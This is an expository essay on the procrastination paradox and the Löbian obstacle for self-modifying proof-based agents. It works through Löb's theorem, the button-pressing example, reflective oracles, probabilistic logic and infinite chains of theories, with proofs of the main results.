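# The procrastination paradox and Nik Weaver's critique of tiling agents

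## Agents that act only on what they can prove

The procrastination paradox is a problem in the theory of artificial agents that reason by formal proof. Such an agent takes an action only after it has proved that the action achieves its goal. It has trouble relying on proofs that it did not find itself, such as those from another machine, a successor that it builds, or its own later self. An agent that trusts these proofs too little can neither delegate work nor change its own program, but one that trusts them fully can postpone its goal forever, with each version relying on the next to achieve it. The paradox is named for this endless postponement. Anyone who designs such an agent therefore needs a precise rule for when one reasoner may act on what another has proved.

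Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Tiling agents follow a decision rule that approves building successors much like themselves, without end, as one tile follows another across a floor. The paper quotes remarks about the reasoning of a "rational actor" from *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* (2005) by Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis. Weaver immediately thought that his work on "assertible" statements, those for which there is a perfect rational justification, was relevant to the problem, and he wrote a reply. MIRI (2013) had scheduled a workshop on the Löbian obstacle and related questions for 14 to 20 December of that year. According to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and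 a new paper* (2013), Weaver attended the first day and gave a tutorial on his reply. He thanks the participants in the 20 December version of his *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013).

In a later interview with MIRI, Weaver gave an everyday example of the difficulty. An engineer who reasons within a fixed formal system wants to build a spaceship, but must first be sure that it will not blow up. The proof is tedious, so the engineer writes a program to work out the details, proves that the program functions correctly, and runs it. The program reports success, so the engineer knows that a proof of the ship's safety exists, but still does not know that the ship is safe. To know that, the engineer must go through the proof line by line, despite already knowing that every line will check out. Most people would skip this step and build the ship.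 The obvious remedy is to let the engineer infer "it is so" from "there is a proof", but two theorems of mathematical logic are obstacles to this.

### Provability, consistency and soundness

A formal system consists of an exact language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving further sentences, all so explicit that a computer could check any alleged proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, the usual first-order axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. ("First-order" means that the axioms quantify over numbers only, and never over sets of numbers.)

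The sentences of PA are about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to use them to express facts about proofs. He assigned a code number to every formula and every proof. "n is the code of a proof of the formula with code m" is then a relation between two numbers that a computer can check and the language of arithmetic can express. Prov_S(A) is the arithmetical sentence "there is an n such that n is the code of a proof of A in S", which means that the formula A has a proof in the system S.

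When S contains PA, three facts about this sentence do nearly all the work in what follows. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* list them as the Hilbert-Bernays-Löb provability conditions:

- **P1.** If S proves A, then S proves Prov_S(A). Given an actual proof, S can verify its code number by calculation.
- **P2.** S proves that if Prov_S(A → B) and Prov_S(A), then Prov_S(B). Write the two proofs one after the other, add B as a last line, and you have a proof of B.
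- **P3.** S proves that if Prov_S(A), then Prov_S(Prov_S(A)). This is P1 again, now carried out inside S. For PA the verification takes about a dozen tedious pages.

All three conditions lead towards more provability claims. None leads from Prov_S(A) back to A, which is the step that the engineer wants.

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1. It is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers. A sound system is consistent, since 0 = 1 is false, but a consistent system can be unsound. The easiest example comes from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). So if PA is consistent, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent", formally Prov_PA(0 = 1),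 does not produce a contradiction, because a contradiction would amount to a proof in PA that PA is consistent. The enlarged system is therefore consistent, but it is unsound because its new axiom is false.

This system proves its own inconsistency, since every proof in PA is also a proof in the larger system. Because anything follows from a contradiction, it also proves, for every sentence, that PA contains a proof of that sentence. An agent that used this system, and treated a proof of "PA proves that the ship is safe" as sufficient reason to build the ship, would build any ship. Consistency is therefore too weak a guarantee for an agent that acts on proofs that other proofs exist.

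A false axiom about numbers can fail to cause a contradiction because it can hold in a structure other than the ordinary numbers. A structure in which some axioms all hold is called a model of them. The standard model of PA is the ordinary natural numbers, but PA also has nonstandard models, which contain all the ordinary numbers and extra "infinite" ones beyond them. To see that such models exist, we can add to PA a new symbol c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite set of these axioms holds in the ordinary numbers if c stands for a large enough number. The compactness theorem, a basic theorem of first-order logic, then implies that PA has a model in which all of them hold, so c is larger than every ordinary number there. PA + "PA is inconsistent" has only nonstandard models. Each contains an element that satisfies the formula for "code of a proof of 0 = 1", but that element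 is infinite, so it doesn't code a proof that anyone could write down.

A designer would like the agent's system to affirm its own soundness. No single sentence of arithmetic can express this, because arithmetic has no formula that defines truth for its own sentences (a theorem of Alfred Tarski's). What one can write down is a separate statement for each formula A:

Prov_S(A) → A

The soundness schema for S consists of all statements of the form "if A is provable in S, then A". When A is 0 = 1, the statement is equivalent to "S does not prove 0 = 1", which says that S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent S that contains PA can prove this instance. Löb's theorem covers the other instances, showing that S can prove one only if it already proves the corresponding A.

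### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that it is, and his argument established more generally that if a system S containing PA proves Prov_S(A) → A, then S proves A.

The proof has the same shape as Curry's paradox, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* presents as a proof that Santa Claus exists. Take the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose it is true. Then if it is true, Santa Claus exists, and we have supposed that it is true, so he exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. This conditional is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because arithmetic cannot express "true". It can express "provable", and replacing "true" with "provable" turns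 the argument into a theorem.

Write Prov for Prov_S, and suppose that S proves Prov(A) → A.

1. The diagonal lemma, Gödel's device for constructing self-referring sentences, supplies a sentence L such that S proves L ↔ (Prov(L) → A).
2. In particular S proves L → (Prov(L) → A). By P1, S proves Prov(L → (Prov(L) → A)).
3. Two uses of P2 turn this into Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(A)).
4. By P3, S proves Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)).
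5. From steps 3 and 4, S proves Prov(L) → Prov(A).
6. By the supposition S proves Prov(A) → A, so with step 5 it proves Prov(L) → A.
7. By step 1 that is equivalent to L, so S proves L.
8. By P1, S proves Prov(L).
9. From steps 6 and 8, S proves A.

The argument uses the supposition at step 6. Without it, S can still prove "if L is provable, then A is provable", but the argument can go no further.

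Löb's theorem implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If S proved its own consistency, it would prove Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1.

The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, because if S proves A, it also proves "if B, then A" for any sentence B, including Prov(A). Together with Löb's theorem, this means that S proves "if Prov(A), then A" exactly when A is already a theorem, so the instances of its soundness schema that it can prove are useless. The diagonal lemma lets us write down a system that has its own soundness schema among its axioms, but by Löb's theorem that system proves every sentence, including 0 = 1.

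### How an agent tries to approve its successor

The agent of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff has a goal, G, and a system S in which it searches for proofs. It takes an action only if it has proved in S that taking the action achieves G. A sentence whose proof permits an action in this way is a license for the action. (S needs some vocabulary beyond arithmetic here, to speak of actions and of G; nothing in Löb's argument depends on its absence.)

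Suppose the agent can build a successor that reasons in the same system S and obeys the same rule. Before building it, the agent must prove the sentence "if I build the successor, then G". The natural argument for that sentence has five lines, and the agent has to carry out all of them within S. Let b be any action the successor might take.

1. If I build the successor, it will take some action b.
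2. If the successor takes b, then Prov_S(if the successor takes b, then G).
3. If Prov_S(if the successor takes b, then G), then: if the successor takes b, then G.
4. So if the successor takes b, then G.
5. So if I build the successor, then G.

Line 1 is an assumption about the situation. It might hold, for example, because the successor has a crude method of reaching the goal to fall back on while it looks for a better one. The agent can get line 2 by reading the successor's program, which contains the rule that the successor acts only on proofs. Lines 4 and 5 are elementary logic. Line 3 is an instance of the soundness schema for S, and S proves it only if S already proves "if the successor takes b, then G".

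So the agent can approve the successor only by proving beforehand, for every action that it cannot otherwise rule out, that the action would achieve the goal. The engineer could check a finished proof, but the agent's successor does not exist yet and has proved nothing, and the agent does not know which action the successor will choose. If the agent worked all this out in advance, it would have done the successor's thinking itself, and there would be little point in building one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to approve a successor through general facts about how the successor chooses, without predicting its particular choices. They call this requirement the Vingean principle. Löb's theorem blocks this kind of approval when both reason in the same system, which is known as the Löbian obstacle.

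The obstacle also arises for an agent that never modifies itself. Such an agent will choose by the same rule at the next moment, and if its plan depends on those later choices, it needs to prove line 3 about itself.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, both then at MIRI, reached the same point in 2014 with a different sort of agent. Their paper *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* describes an agent with a default action for each observation and a clever component, the "suggester", that it does not fully trust. The suggester may propose another action, but it must attach a proof, in some theory T, that the proposal's expected utility is at least that of the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the check fails. Its designers can conclude that it never does worse than the default policy, because it departs from the default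 only when T proves that the alternative is at least as good, and they believe what T proves. The agent cannot use the same argument to justify a successor of the same design, because T cannot establish that what T proves is true. If T did prove, for each possible action, that the action is at least as good as the default whenever T proves that it is, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default. This is absurd, since it would make the default policy the worst one possible.

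Fallenstein and Soares find the same obstacle in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. The machine cannot prove that a rewritten version using the same theory is reliable. It also has to prove that rewriting is better than carrying on as it is, but it cannot prove that its present theory is consistent. If the theory is inconsistent, carrying on might lead the machine, through a bogus proof, to the best possible policy, and no rewrite could be strictly better than that.

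Fallenstein and Soares grant that reasoning about the physical world by formal logic is unrealistic. They defend the model on the grounds that logic is the natural tool for reasoning about the source code of a future version, where an agent may want very high confidence. They also argue that changing the tool need not remove the difficulty, since a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities to try to get round the Löbian obstacle, is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. That one case makes it unsafe to assume that probabilities solve the problem, but it does not settle what would happen in every other framework.

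### A ladder of theories

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving its own soundness schema, but the system may still be able to prove the schema for a weaker one. The simplest way round the obstacle, which Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, therefore uses a sequence of theories in which each proves the soundness schema for the one before. Let T0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T1 be T0 together with the soundness schema for T0, let T2 be T1 together with the soundness schema for T1, and so on. Every theory in the sequence is consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite number whose existence set theorists commonly assume.

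If the first agent reasons in T7 and its successor in T6, Prov_S becomes Prov_T6 in line 3 of the argument. That line is an axiom of T7, so the agent can approve the successor. The successor can in turn approve one that reasons in T5, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in T0, which has no schema for any theory below it, so it cannot use the argument again.

Beginning at level 70 or 7,000 postpones the end without removing it. Beginning at an infinite level doesn't remove it either. One can certainly collect all the theories T0, T1, T2, ... into a single theory that vouches for each of them, but an agent that reasons in the collected theory has to give its successor some particular level on the ladder, and from there the countdown is finite. (The same holds for levels higher still, because a descending sequence of the infinite numbers that logicians use to count such levels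 always comes to an end.)

The descent also makes the agents mathematically weaker. For each particular number n, T6 proves by calculation that n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in T6. T7 also proves the general statement that no number is such a code, but T6 does not, since that would be a proof of its own consistency. Each generation of agents therefore loses theorems that the previous one could prove, whereas one hopes that a machine that rewrites itself will become more capable.

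Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* gives a reason to be cautious about eliminating the descent. In its example, a young mathematician is sure of a surprising theorem because she heard it from her thesis advisor, who reasons exactly as she does and never states a theorem without a proof. The advisor's proof is that he heard it from his own advisor, who heard it from his, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has checked that the previous person was reliable, but nobody has ever proved the theorem. Fallenstein argues that this cannot happen with a sound system, because each person could accept the word only of someone who used a weaker system, so the chain would have to end with someone who had actually proved the theorem. Fallenstein offers this as an intuition, without a formal proof, and concludes that under any satisfactory rule of trust something has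 to decrease along the chain, though preferably something other than mathematical strength. The agent that reasons in plain ZFC meets this condition in the crudest way, since it accepts nobody's word at all and so presses a button now if the alternative is to leave it to its later self.

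## How trust in a successor leads an agent to postpone its task forever

Fallenstein and Soares use an example that reduces the problem of trust to a single choice. An agent's goal is for a certain button to be pressed, at any time. At each time step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its source code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. Nothing prevents it from pressing the button, so the task should be trivial.

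Suppose, however, that the agent trusts its own later reasoning. It can then argue as follows.

1. Suppose I do not press now. At the next step I will be in the same situation, running the same program.
2. That program waits only when it has found an argument that the button will still get pressed. So at the next step I will either press or have found such an argument.
3. If I press, the goal is achieved. If I have found an argument that a later version will press, then a later version will press.
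4. Either way the goal is achieved, so I lose nothing by waiting now.

The agent therefore waits. At the next step it reasons the same way and waits again, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares compare it to a person who always plans to do some piece of work "later".

The fault is in the second half of step 3. Steps 1 and 2 are true even in the history where nobody presses, because at every time step the agent has found an argument, namely this one, but its conclusion is false in that history. Step 3 infers that the conclusion is true because an argument for it exists, as the engineer wanted to do with the spaceship. That seemed harmless for the ship, since the program had found its proof by ordinary means. Here the argument at each time step depends on the argument at the next, and none of them establishes that anybody presses.

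The agent is also wrong to suppose that it can press the button later. Its program is deterministic and its situation never changes, so it makes the same choice at every step and will never press the button if it doesn't do so at the first.

### The argument as a formal proof

This reasoning becomes a machine-checkable proof in Fallenstein and Soares's suggester-verifier design, where the agent departs from its default action only if the suggester provides a proof in a theory T. In the button problem, there is only one possible observation, the actions are 1 (press) and 0 (wait), and the default is to press.

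Write v(1) and v(0) for the expected utilities of pressing and waiting, and n for the action that the next version of the agent takes. Then:

v(1) = 1
v(0) = v(n)

To make the agent wait, the suggester has to prove v(0) ≥ v(1).

If the next version presses, then v(0) = v(1) = 1, which is right because a delay of one step doesn't reduce the value. If the next version waits, the second equation becomes v(0) = v(0), which any number satisfies, so we have to find the value from the story instead. A version that waits once waits forever, and a button that nobody presses has no value, so v(0) = 0.

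Now let T be a theory that extends ZFC and includes its own soundness schema. The suggester can construct this proof in T:

1. Either T proves v(n) ≥ v(1), or n is the default action 1. (This follows from the program of the next version.)
2. If T proves v(n) ≥ v(1), then v(n) ≥ v(1). (This uses the soundness schema, with one instance for each of the two actions.)
3. If n = 1, then v(n) = v(1), so again v(n) ≥ v(1).
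4. So v(n) ≥ v(1).
5. Since v(0) = v(n), it follows that v(0) ≥ v(1).

The proof passes the agent's check, so the agent waits. The next version receives the same proof from the same suggester and waits too. Line 2 formalizes the step that failed in the informal argument.

The button gives a second way, besides Löb's theorem, to see that such a theory is inconsistent. Once the suggester has supplied the proof, a finite calculation shows that the agent waits. That calculation can be done in T, so T also proves n = 0 and hence v(0) = 0, which contradicts line 5.

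The inconsistent theory proves that any action is a good one, but the five-line argument does not use a contradiction. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal argument needs only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, whatever form that trust takes. It also applies where no single theory proves its own soundness. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem that if each theory in an infinite series proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models.

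### Why an agent that reasons in ZFC presses

If the agent uses plain ZFC instead of T, the proof stops at line 2, because ZFC does not contain its own soundness schema. Mathematicians generally assume that ZFC is consistent. This is the Löbian obstacle again. The agent cannot justify leaving the button to its next version, so it takes the default action and presses it. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox.

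If ZFC is consistent, even a cleverer suggester could not find some other proof that waiting is acceptable. Suppose it supplied a valid proof in ZFC of v(0) ≥ v(1). The agent would then wait, and so would every later version. One could prove this in ZFC by running the suggester and checking its output, so ZFC would also prove v(0) = 0 and contradict itself.

For this agent, v(0) ≥ v(1) is true, because its next version would press and so one step of delay would do no harm. An observer could prove this in ZFC by running the suggester and seeing that it produced no valid proof in favour of waiting. The suggester cannot supply the same proof, because the agent would act on it and make its conclusion false.

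This becomes Gödel's construction if the suggester is ideal, meaning that it finds a proof whenever one exists and reports failure otherwise. The agent then waits exactly when ZFC proves v(0) ≥ v(1). If ZFC proves this sentence, the agent waits forever and the sentence is false. If ZFC does not prove it, the agent presses and the sentence is true. The sentence is therefore equivalent to its own unprovability, like the sentence in Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. An agent would be correct to believe it, but an agent that could prove it would wait forever.

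The ZFC agent avoids postponing forever only because it cannot approve any successor on the general ground that the successor reasons well. It would refuse an excellent successor for the same reason that it refuses to wait. A better rule of trust must approve the excellent successor and still ensure that the button gets pressed. Weaver's delegation scheme in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* must also meet this test, since it lets agents act on assertible statements.

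### Oracles in place of proofs

Gödel's and Löb's theorems depend on the details of formal proof, so one might hope to escape the paradox by not relying on proofs. The obvious alternative is for an agent to predict what its successors will do. It cannot do this simply by running their programs, because if each program runs the next, none finishes.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this with a reflective oracle, O, an idealized device that no ordinary computer could replace. O answers questions about the behaviour of randomized programs, including programs that themselves consult O. Each question is roughly whether a given program M returns 1 with probability greater than a given p. The oracle answers 1 if the probability is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, at random if need be.

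The oracle avoids a paradox because it may give either answer when the probability equals the threshold. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above one half, then returns the opposite of the answer. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But the oracle can answer 1 or 0 with equal probability. The program then returns 1 with probability exactly one half, so either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for all such questions at once.

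An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1, whose expected utilities u(0) and u(1) lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, which exceeds one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half and takes the action that the oracle returns.

For the button, number the time steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, and put one agent at each step. Every agent gets utility 1 if it or a later agent presses, and 0 otherwise. Two programs describe step i:

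- **Aᵢ** returns 1 if agent i presses.
- **Bᵢ** is meant to return 1 if agent i or any later agent presses. It returns 1 with the same probability as "Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁ returns 1".

Pressing gives agent i a utility of 1. Waiting gives it q, the probability that Bᵢ₊₁ returns 1. The program that the agent asks about therefore returns 1 with probability 1 − q/2. If q is below 1, this is more than one half and the agent must press. If q is exactly 1, waiting is as good as pressing, and the agent may do either. (The definition Aᵢ = 1 − O(Bᵢ₊₁, 1) gives the same rule in one line.)

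Bᵢ gets the right probability from the oracle, because running Bᵢ₊₁ directly would set off an endless series of calls. It queries the oracle on whether the probability of "Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁" is above one half, then tosses a fair coin. On heads, it returns the oracle's answer. On tails, it queries again with a threshold of one quarter if the answer was 0 or three quarters if the answer was 1, and it keeps halving the interval in this way. Each round has an even chance of being the last, so the procedure finishes with probability 1.

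Every Bᵢ must now return 1 with certainty. If some Bᵢ returned 1 with probability below 1, then so would Bᵢ₊₁, because Bᵢ₊₁ is at most as likely to return 1 as Bᵢ is. Agent i would then have to press, so Bᵢ would return 1 with certainty, which contradicts the assumption.

So each agent is certain that a later one will press, and each is free to wait. The oracle's conditions allow every agent to press, or every tenth agent, or none. If none presses, the predictions still agree with one another. Bᵢ returns 1 because Bᵢ₊₁ does, Bᵢ₊₁ returns 1 because Bᵢ₊₂ does, and so on. The conditions connect each prediction to the next but never require any agent to press.

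This result is weaker than the one for the self-trusting theory T, where the agent has a proof in favour of waiting and waits whenever the suggester offers it. With the oracle, the agent might press the button or might not, so a designer who wants it pressed has no guarantee.

The failure is easy to miss because reflective oracles work well for finite games. Fallenstein and colleagues show that when finitely many agents of this kind play a game, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own action. The endless chain in which nobody presses is not an equilibrium of the real game, since any agent could raise its utility from 0 to 1 by pressing. Reflective oracles are still used for reasoning about other reasoners. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) uses one to select a consistent set of beliefs for players who must form beliefs about each other's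 strategies. But in the button problem, several consistent sets of beliefs exist, and some of them are false.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

Reflective oracles grew out of an earlier attempt to weaken the demand for proof. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents a probabilistic logic by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and calls the result a loophole in Tarski's theorem about truth. The logic assigns a probability, P, to every sentence, including sentences about P. Under its reflection principle, if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the logic assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

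Fallenstein and Soares cite this system as open to the same paradox, and MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions a short technical report by Fallenstein on the subject, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*. In a short version of the argument, let Fₙ be the sentence "some agent presses at step n or later". Suppose the agent at step n presses exactly when P(Fₙ₊₁) is below 1, and P assigns probability 1 to the statement that all the agents follow this rule.

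1. Suppose that P(Fₙ) is below 1 for some n. Fₙ₊₁ implies Fₙ, so P(Fₙ₊₁) is below 1 too.
2. Choose a fraction c between P(Fₙ₊₁) and 1. By the reflection principle, P gives probability 1 to "P(Fₙ₊₁) is below c".
3. P therefore gives probability 1 to "agent n presses", and so to Fₙ. This contradicts the supposition.
4. So P(Fₙ) = 1 for every n, and by their rule all the agents wait.

The logic therefore assigns probability 1 to a press that never happens. This isn't a contradiction, because the reflection principle covers only ranges of probability, not exact values. The logic can assign probability 1 to P(Fₙ) being above 0.999, or above any other fraction less than 1, without assigning probability 1 to P(Fₙ) being exactly 1. So it can consistently assign probability 1 to the claim that at some step P(Fₙ) is below 1 by less than any ordinary positive fraction, and that the agent presses at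 that step. In fact, P(Fₙ) is exactly 1 at every step.

The forum post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* limits how far this can be repaired by representing more facts about the logic within it. A probability assignment is coherent if it respects the logical relations between sentences. The post proves that no coherent assignment with the reflection principle can give even a small positive probability to its own coherence together with a statement of the principle inside the logic. In the comments, one participant proposes the opposite approach, a principle so loose that the logic could never assign an eventual press a probability above 1 − ε, for some small ε. Others doubt that a sufficiently general version can exist for small ε, but they don't check the details.

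### Does an infinite future matter?

All these versions resemble a recursive program without a base case. A program that computes the factorial of n from the factorial of n − 1 needs a separate rule for 0, or it never returns a number. Similarly, the agent's argument shows that an earlier version of the agent may wait if a later one presses, but not that any version does. The relation between an agent and its successor is not well-founded, meaning that it allows an infinite sequence in which each member depends on the next.

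The paradox disappears when the relation is well-founded. Suppose the last possible step is step 10. The agent there has no successor to rely on, so it must press, and the agents at steps 0 to 9 are right to be certain that somebody will. In the oracle version, B₁₁ always returns 0, so agent 10 again has to press, and all the earlier predictions are true. The ladder of theories is also well-founded. An agent that starts in T7 and moves down one theory each time it waits can wait at most seven times. It is then the plain ZFC agent, and it presses.

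I think this diagnosis is right, but it does not yet give a designer a rule of trust.

The five-line proof mentions only one successor, so an agent that checks it line by line will not find an induction with a missing case. The designer must impose well-foundedness from outside, and doing so with the ladder of theories means giving up mathematical strength.

A more dismissive objection is that no real machine has an infinite future, so endless postponement cannot happen. A deadline does help a good deal. In a world that a computer could simulate, a finite calculation settles whether anyone presses by step 1,000, and a consistent system that can do arithmetic cannot prove the wrong answer. A small risk of failure also helps. If the machine has a 1% chance of breaking down before the next step, a later press has a probability of at most 99%, and the oracle agent must press now. Discounting,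 which makes later presses worth less, works similarly, and Fallenstein and Soares use it in one of their partial solutions.

These remedies, however, change the agent's task but not its rule for trusting successors. A deadline alone also lets the agent wait until the last possible moment. And the designers of tiling agents want a rule that can keep approving successors indefinitely, so they cannot assume there will be a last step.

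In Fallenstein and Soares's button problem, pressing at the first step earns the full utility of 1, and the ZFC agent does so. The self-trusting agent fails even though the problem has an easy, optimal answer, so the difficulty of infinite decision problems does not excuse it. That defence would work for a problem in which a press at step t were worth 1 − 1/2ᵗ. Waiting one more step would then always be better, so no best time to press would exist and any agent would do worse than it could have done.

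People see that answer at once, even when they imagine an infinite future. One reply to the sceptic is therefore that a formal rule that misses the answer fails to capture part of human reasoning, and that designers should want to capture that part before they rely on such an agent. The wider aim, which Fallenstein and Soares state in *Vingean Reflection*, is for an agent to reason reliably about its future versions even when they are far more intelligent than it is. A sceptic can accept all this and still think that a puzzle about infinite time deserves little effort.

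The unsoundness is harder to dismiss. A system in which every version trusts the next proves that somebody will press the button when nobody will. Anyone using that system for other purposes, with or without a deadline, needs to know which of its theorems are safe to act on.

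## Infinite chains of theories and the kinds of trust they allow

The ladder of theories fails because it has a bottom, so an obvious remedy is a chain of theories without one. Number the agents 0, 1, 2 and so on in the order they act, and let agent n reason in its own theory, Tₙ. Each Tₙ contains PA and proves the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, so each agent can approve the next, and so on forever. No theory has to prove its own soundness schema, so Löb's theorem does not immediately rule out the chain.

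### The naive chain

The simplest attempt gives each theory the axioms of PA and, for every formula A, the axiom

Prov_Tₙ₊₁(A) → A

A chain that fits this definition exists, although the definition looks circular because T₀ depends on T₁, which depends on T₂, and so on without ever reaching a theory that we already have. The diagonal lemma supplies a single formula that describes the axioms of all the theories at once. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that any two chains that provably fit the definition have the same theorems.

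A chain of inconsistent theories fits the definition. If Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1, then PA proves that it does, and the axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" makes Tₙ inconsistent as well. Since only one chain fits the definition, the naive chain is inconsistent.

A direct proof from Löb's theorem shows more clearly what a repair has to change. Let A be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent".

1. Reason in PA, and suppose that PA proves A.
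2. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. Every Tₙ also proves that if Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, then 0 = 1. So every Tₙ proves 0 = 1.
4. That is what A says.

PA therefore proves Prov_PA(A) → A. By Löb's theorem it proves A, and the theories really are inconsistent.

Step 3 takes place inside PA, so it works only if PA can prove that *every* theory in the chain proves the next one consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently showed that if PA can prove this, and a computer program can list the theories, then the theories are inconsistent. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) gives a new proof. In a consistent chain of this kind, PA may be able to verify any particular link, but it cannot prove the general statement that covers all of them.

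### Herreshoff's conditional chain

Marcello Herreshoff found a way to arrange this. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The theory Tₙ now consists of PA and, for every formula A, the axiom

ψ(n) → (Prov_Tₙ₊₁(A) → A)

If ZF is consistent, then for any particular n, PA can decode n and check that it isn't a proof of a contradiction in ZF. So Tₙ proves ψ(n), and with it the whole soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would prove that ZF is consistent. The argument against the naive chain therefore fails at step 3.

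The proof that the repaired theories are consistent is more roundabout. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* gives a version for a related chain. For Herreshoff's chain, the proof goes as follows.

1. Reason in ZF, and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction.
2. Then ψ(n) is false, and PA can check that it is. The extra axioms of Tₙ therefore add nothing, and Tₙ has the same theorems as PA.
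3. So Tₙ₋₁ is PA with the soundness schema for PA, Tₙ₋₂ is one level higher, and T₀ is n levels above PA. ZF proves that all the theories on this finite ladder are sound, so T₀ is consistent.
4. ZF has now proved "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".
5. Now step outside ZF, and suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZF can verify this by calculation, so by step 4 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF is then inconsistent.

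So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. T₁ is then also consistent, because T₀ proves that it is, and if T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ would prove that as well and contradict itself. The same argument applied to T₁ shows that T₂ is consistent, and so on for every later theory.

The theories are consistent, but they are wrong about ZF. To see this, let B be the sentence "every Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent", and repeat the argument from Löb's theorem. Reason in PA, and suppose that PA proves B. Then every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent. Inside Tₙ there are two cases:

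- If ψ(n) is false, then n codes a contradiction in ZF, so ZF is inconsistent.
- If ψ(n) is true, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is so, and ZF is again inconsistent.

So every Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent, which is what B says. By Löb's theorem PA proves B, and B is true.

Each theory in the chain therefore proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZF, while also proving, for any particular number, that it does not code one. The agents of the previous section made the same mistake about the button. If somebody promised to press the button when a search through the numbers found a contradiction in ZF, an agent that reasoned in T₀ would conclude that the button will be pressed.

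Proof theorists had found such chains independently of work on agents. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit the logician Albert Visser with a computable sequence of consistent theories, each of which proves the soundness schema for the next. Their version of Visser's proof uses almost the same condition about contradictions in ZF.

### The procrastination theorem

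Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that no alternative to Herreshoff's condition can avoid a false belief like the one about ZF. According to their theorem, which Yudkowsky wrote up, if infinitely many theories extend PA and each proves the soundness of the next, then none of them is true of the ordinary numbers. The proof applies to any chain that arithmetic can describe, which includes every chain that a computer can generate.

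The diagonal lemma supplies a formula P such that, for every n,

P(n) ↔ Tₙ does not prove "P(m) holds for some m greater than n"

1. Reason in Tₙ. Either P(n + 1) holds or it does not.
2. If P(n + 1) holds, then P(m) holds for some m greater than n, namely n + 1.
3. If P(n + 1) does not hold, then by the definition of P, Tₙ₊₁ proves "P(m) holds for some m greater than n + 1". Tₙ has the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, so P(m) does hold for some m greater than n + 1, which is also greater than n.
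4. So Tₙ proves "P(m) holds for some m greater than n".
5. By the definition of P, P(n) is therefore false. Nothing in steps 1 to 4 depended on the choice of n, so P is false of every number.
6. But then the sentence that Tₙ proves at step 4 is false too.

If P(n) means "agent n presses the button", then the definition of P is the agents' program, which is to press unless there is a proof that a later agent will. Steps 1 to 4 are agent n's reason for waiting, and step 5 is the conclusion that nobody presses. Giving each agent its own theory, instead of one theory that trusts itself, removes the contradiction, but the agents still never press the button.

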